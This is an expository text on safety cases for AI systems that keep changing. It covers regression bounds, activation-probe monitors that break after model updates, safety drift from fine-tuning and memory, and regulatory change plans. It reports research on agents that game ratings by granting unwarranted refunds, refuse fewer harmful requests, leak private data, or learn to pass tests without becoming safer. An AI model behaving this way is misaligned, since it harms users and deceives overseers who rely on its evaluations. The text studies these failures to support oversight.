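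Multiplying the two bounds for closed lanes assumes that the shuttle and the operator fail independently. If both depend on the same cameras, low sun could blind both at once. Pan and colleagues likewise warn against multiplying the reliabilities of connected AI agents, because agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. The fallback for an AI agent is often a second model that reads its actions and written reasoning and steps in when something looks wrong. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the newest models, some faster than expected. A safety case for a new agent therefore can't simply reuse an old estimate of how often its monitor works.

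An incident log can help estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts this probability at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If a log contains 200 failures and 12 kinds appear only once, the next failure has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind. Like the other estimates, this one holds only while conditions stay the same.

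The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest, so analysts should try to show that it is unsafe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers and left many hazards unresolved. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, although that record hardly covered the conditions they were using it to judge.

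Defenders reply that any approval process can suffer from this bias, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something definite to attack. Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since proposed that every case should list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one. A defeater for the shuttle might be that all 3,000 staged closures used orange cones. The developer would then have to test other markings or exclude streets that use them. The Nimrod's safety case also had reviewers, so listing defeaters is a good answer to Leveson only if the people looking for them are independent of the developer and can delay the launch.

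## What tests made before release are worth once the system changes

The safety case for the hypothetical shuttle stopped being valid as soon as its software changed, even though most updates leave most behaviour alone. People who want a map of a system's limits tend to favour strict rules like this. People who favour continual learning answer that a system can't keep up with its environment if every update must wait for a full round of approval. The two groups disagree about how much of the old evidence still applies after an update and what it would take to replace the rest.

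### How an update weakens old evidence

A test result describes one version of a system. Let p_old be the failure rate of the version that took the test and p_new the failure rate after an update. The updated version can fail where the old one also failed, or it can fail where the old one succeeded. Engineers call the second kind of failure a regression. If r is the share of cases that are regressions, then

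p_new ≤ p_old + r.

Tests run before an update limit the old failure rate but provide no information about what share of cases the update breaks. Suppose 30,000 trials without a failure put the old rate at no more than 1 in 10,000. If the update breaks 1 case in 100, the new failure rate can be about 100 times that limit.

Replacing the lost evidence can be cheaper than starting again. A regression can occur only where the two versions give different outputs, and an operator can count disagreements without knowing the right answers. If the versions agree on 98% of 30,000 new cases, people need to check only the other 600. If they find no regressions, r is at most 1 in 10,000 by the rule of three, so p_new is at most 2 in 10,000. (Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, so both together hold with at least 90%.)

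This works well for a program that classifies photographs but badly for a self-driving car or an agent, because the first different action leads to a different situation, and later outputs are no longer comparable. It is also a lot of work for a system that changes often. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or about 1,750 versions a year, each with its own r.

### Monitors that no longer fit

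Operators use monitors to catch failures the tests missed, but developers also tune each monitor to one version of the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor calibrated on the released version may raise alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, and may miss new kinds of failure.

Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag things such as harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four tasks on two open models, then applied up to twelve kinds of routine update to the models without changing the probes. Duan counted how often a probe's AUC, its chance of ranking a true case above a false one, fell by 0.05 or more. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, caused such a drop in about 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on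 new examples, caused such a drop in 43–54% of cases and left about one probe in seven too weak to use.

The updated models still held most of the information. Probes that Duan retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, and a correction that needed no labelled examples repaired all 111 damaged cases in a follow-up test. An operator can therefore fix this kind of damage easily, but has to check for it first.

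Checking only a probe's AUC after a model update can miss a large change in its false-alarm rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's alarm threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated public version. Although the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

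An update can raise the false-alarm rate without changing the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but many harmless prompts cross the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would then get about 150,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and staff would probably start to ignore them. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

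### Drift after ordinary updates

Fazl Barez's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes push back when it refuses a request. Many have honest reasons, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction would refuse less and less, without anyone attacking it.

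Experiments on real models have found large changes of this kind. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares general models with their medical versions on high-risk medical questions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that improve themselves through experience.

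| What changed | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical conversations | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% | *SafeTune* |
| Fine-tuning into an "UltraMedical" model | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 61.2% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
| A different medical fine-tuning of the same model | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 4.8% | *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* |
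| Three rounds of coding lessons added to memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Automatic redesign of an agent's workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |

In the first experiment, the model's score on a test of medical knowledge fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. An operator who re-tested only the skill the update was meant to serve would have seen little reason to reject it. The language of the test also matters. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after one round of harmless fine-tuning in that language. Fine-tuning the same model in other languages generally made it look safer on English tests.

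The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which used different tests, found that the UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, the opposite of the result in the table, while safety got worse in three other medical families. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that the safety verdict on a fine-tuned model can depend on the benchmark and the judge. They also found that some fine-tuned models answer incoherently and that automatic judges score such answers unreliably. A single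 safety score is therefore a reason to investigate an update, but a poor estimate of how much harm the update would do.

### Drift through memory alone

In the table's memory result, the agent became less likely to refuse harmful coding requests even though the model's weights never changed. The agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds and summarised what it had learned as strategies. With those strategies in its context, it refused about half of the harmful requests, where before it had refused nearly all of them. Telling it to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals only to 66.9%.

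Shao and colleagues also followed two systems over time. Models that trained themselves on their own exercises became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. A customer service agent with a memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, but its behavior had collapsed by round 60. In between, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Regular tests would give good warning of a gradual decline but could easily miss the start of a sudden one. The second result comes from one simulated agent and ten test queries, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

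Changes in a system's behavior that come from its environment are easily mistaken for effects of its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox as the company approached its collapse. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time, but they also did so for an assistant with no memory, because the volume of email grew and its subjects became more sensitive.

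The researchers saved copies of the assistant's memory at several points and gave each copy the same fixed set of requests. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the assistant with memory behaved unsafely, the one without it behaved safely, and the unsafe content could have come from a stored record. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's file. Across eight memory designs, such violations became more common as memory grew, even without an attacker. The rates were highest for requests the researchers had picked because they caused trouble in a pilot run, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

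### Readable changes and bounded changes

An update is easier to assess if people can read it and if there is a limit to how far it can move the system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones and legible updates from inscrutable ones, and both distinctions are matters of degree. An unbounded learner can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. If it learns through its weights, people can't simply open a file to see what it has learned or delete the part that went wrong.

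Text memories are usually among the safer ways for a system to change. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), a user had 24 routine exchanges with an agent and at one point told it to carry out small recurring tasks without asking for confirmation. No single message was harmful, but by the end the agent was too ready to act on its own. It had written its new defaults to a plain text file, where an operator could have found and removed them. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that agents store as little as possible and that people be able to review and revoke it.

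But reviewers can miss problems even in updates they can read. The coding strategies in the experiment by Shao and colleagues were text, and they still undid much of the model's safety behaviour. A reviewer who looked only for harmful instructions might have approved them. The LessWrong post also notes that an agent can copy text files easily, so bad habits could spread between agents. The post expresses cautious optimism that tests before release will be good enough for bounded text updates, even though months of accumulated memory are hard to simulate realistically.

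Weight updates can also be bounded. A compressed model stores each weight as the nearest of a few permitted values. If every number between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5, an update can move a weight from 0.5 to 0.53 and it will still round to 0.5. *In-Cell Learning* stores new facts only in changes that stay within these rounding ranges. It keeps the changes in a separate file, which the operator can remove to get back exactly the released model. After each of six successive updates, all 6.9 billion weights under this constraint still rounded to their stored values.

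The guarantee covers undoing the update, and the method's inventors say that tests of the released model don't transfer to the updated one. Small changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in behaviour. By the end of one cycle of updates, the score on a standard common-sense test had fallen by 13.7 points.

### Testing where a system could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study the paths a learning system can take. Let z be the system's internal state, including its weights, memories and current conversation, and let p(· | z, x) be the probability distribution of its answers to an input x. In a frozen system z never changes, so a test result applies to every user on every day. In a system that learns, each copy's z depends on its experience, so a service with a million users may have a million different states.

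The first goal is to identify which behaviours a system could develop and how likely each is, in ordinary use or under attack. The second is to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change, early enough for someone to intervene.

To make the map, evaluators would put many copies through long series of interactions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. They would write some of the interactions, have simulated users react to the system in others, and let the system choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals they would switch off learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. They would switch it off because, as the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a system that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

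The results would then be used to train a forecasting program to predict a copy's later behaviour from its current state and expected interactions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues have built a small part of such a sandbox with their saved memories and fixed requests, but nobody has yet shown that the forecasts work for a general-purpose system that learns over months.

In this scheme, each data point is a copy's whole history instead of a single answer. If 1,000 copies each live through six simulated months and none goes wrong, the rule of three limits the share that go wrong to 0.3%. With 100,000 copies in use, up to 300 could still go wrong, and the limit holds only if the simulated months resemble real ones.

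Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that could defeat the plan. One is sensitivity to small differences, the property that makes weather hard to forecast. If two copies start a distance δ apart and the gap grows at a rate λ, it reaches a size Δ after a time

t = ln(Δ/δ)/λ.

If the gap doubles every week and evaluators can measure a copy's state with an error one thousandth the size of a difference that matters, their forecast will hold for about ten weeks. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend it by only another ten weeks.

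The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and doesn't leave. A ball dropped on hilly ground settles in the valley below it, so a tester who always drops it in the same place won't discover the other valleys. The refund agent may be an example, since each refund that earned a high rating would have strengthened the habit. Evaluators can prove that either problem exists with one or two histories, but they can't rule it out with any number of good ones.

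They propose finding out how serious these problems are, starting with today's systems, and then building systems that are easier to test. One option is a learning rule that makes copies more alike when they have the same experiences. If each step cuts the gap between two copies by 10%, about 35% of it remains after ten steps. A developer could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or have learning pause automatically when forecasts become unreliable. The trade-off is that a very stable learner may also be hard to correct once it has learned a bad habit.

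Pacchiardi and colleagues argue against relying only on output filters, as some critics propose, because filters may miss new abilities or detect them too late. Others would test the system fully after every learning step, as researchers do with narrow learners, but Pacchiardi and colleagues say this is impossible when a general-purpose system learns separately for each user. They have no proof against the critic who thinks both obstacles are unavoidable, and they say only experiments can settle the question. That is a fair reply, but it means operators can't yet rely on forecasts to decide whether an update is safe.

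### Approving the product or the procedure

The strictest practical approach is to freeze the system and certify each new version from scratch. This ensures that the test evidence applies to the version in use, and it suits systems that change rarely and can do great harm.

Regulators can instead approve the update procedure in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, finalized two years later, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes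 every test in the plan.

Under such a plan, the manufacturer has to justify the update procedure rather than each new version. The procedure can be tested. For example, a manufacturer could run it on the last five years of records and count how many harmful updates it would have let through. But a plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw, so it suits a program that will need retraining for new scanners much better than an assistant that learns whatever its users teach it.

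A developer can also compare every update with the version in service and withdraw the update if it does worse. *ContinualDrive* scores driving planners this way, unlike the three earlier driving benchmarks in its comparison. For robots that learn by changing their weights, *Physical AI* calls for version control and regression tests, with updates made offline and checked before release. The developer can send the new weights to a robot before switching them on, so the old version keeps working during the final checks.

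Monitoring in service is the last layer, and the only one that takes place under current conditions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest channels for reporting problems, similar to those doctors use to report the side effects of drugs. But monitoring alone detects a failure only after someone has been exposed to it.

### An update to an eye-screening program

These regimes work best in combination. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 40 clinics use a program to read photographs of the retina and decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Together they see 2,000 patients a week. Some clinics have bought a new type of camera, and the developer has retrained the program to handle its images.

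| Step | What happens | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Check against the plan | The developer compares the change with those the regulator approved in advance | The update does more than add a camera, in which case it needs a new application |
| Archive test | The update reads 300 photographs of sight-threatening disease from each type of camera | It misses any of them |
| Shadow running for four weeks | The update reads every new photograph, but staff see only the deployed version's answer | It is right in fewer than 134 of 240 disagreements, or misses a sight-threatening case that the deployed version caught |
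| Limited release for eight weeks | Two clinics use the update while the deployed version runs in the background | It misses such a case, or staff fail a drill in switching back |
| Full release | Specialists re-read 300 all-clear photographs a month | They find five or more missed cases in a month |

A clean archive test limits the miss rate for sight-threatening disease to 1% for each camera, so a good average across cameras can't hide a failure on one camera.

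During shadow running, the two versions disagree on 240 of the 8,000 patients (3%). Each version either refers a patient or doesn't, so exactly one is right in each disagreement. If they were equally good, the update would be right in about 120 of these cases, and it would be right in 134 or more by luck less than 5% of the time. The specialists have to review only these 240 patients. They wouldn't notice a mistake that both versions make, which is why the archive test comes first.

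The final audit is the weakest step, and its size largely determines how long a hidden fault lasts once an update is in full use. If 0.5% of all-clear results are wrong, specialists should find one or two missed cases a month, and would find five or more, enough to trigger the audit, by chance in about 2% of months. If the miss rate doubled, they would find that many in only about 18% of months. The audit would take more than five months on average to trigger, and the program could have missed roughly 200 extra patients by then. If the audit covered 1,500 photographs a month with a limit of 14 missed cases, it would have about a 64% chance of catching the problem in the first month.

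The plan should compare each update with the version the regulator first approved as well as with the current one. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten approved updates could turn a program that finds 90% of disease into one that finds 80%. Jean Feng and colleagues, who study approval rules for medical software, call this gradual decline bio-creep.

Rolling back an update restores the old program but not the old conditions. If a clinic has since bought the new camera, a version that never learned to process its images may no longer be a safe fallback there.

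### What European law requires

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must design them to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The refund agent is a simple case of such a feedback loop. The article also requires all high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

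Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A provider must repeat the check after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This is close to the American approach. The article doesn't specify how precise the description must be, and the precision required will decide whether the exemption covers open-ended learning or only planned retraining.

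Neither article binds providers yet. The Act originally set their start date as August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. As of December 2026, the eye-screening program would fall under Europe's existing medical device law, which has its own rules on changes to approved products. For cars, the Act leaves most requirements to vehicle approval law, so the two articles won't apply directly to a driving system even after the new dates. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

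### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

Slow approval also harms people, because a deployed version that is getting worse stays in use during the review. Which policy does less harm depends mainly on how fast that version is getting worse.

Suppose that an update has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. While patients wait for a good update, the old version makes e avoidable errors a week. A bad update would add 100 errors a week if everyone used it, and staff would take eight weeks to notice. A full review takes 12 weeks and catches every bad update, so it leads to an expected 0.9 × 12 × e avoidable errors. Immediate release leads to an expected 0.1 × 8 × 100 = 80. Releasing the update to 5% of patients for eight weeks leads to an expected 0.9 × 8 × 0.95 × e among those who wait, plus 4 from the chance that the update is bad.

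| Policy | Expected errors if e = 2 | Expected errors if e = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 22 | 216 |
| Limited release first | 18 | 141 |
| Immediate release | 80 | 80 |

When the old version decays slowly, limited release does best and immediate release does by far the worst. When it decays quickly, immediate release does best and full review does worst. Limited and immediate release do equally well at about 11 avoidable errors a week. So the argument that a system should never stop learning is strongest where conditions change fast and weak where they barely change.

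The calculation is biased towards updating quickly in two ways. It treats all errors as equal, though a bad update might cause harm that no later correction can repair. It also assumes that staff will notice a bad update within eight weeks, and the audit above would usually take longer. However, if the review took a year, waiting would do about four times as much harm as the table shows.

An operator can often keep using the old version except where it has become unreliable. The clinics with the new camera could send the photographs it takes to human specialists while the update is tested, and the other clinics could carry on as before. This takes staff time, and the operator must know which cases the old version can no longer handle.
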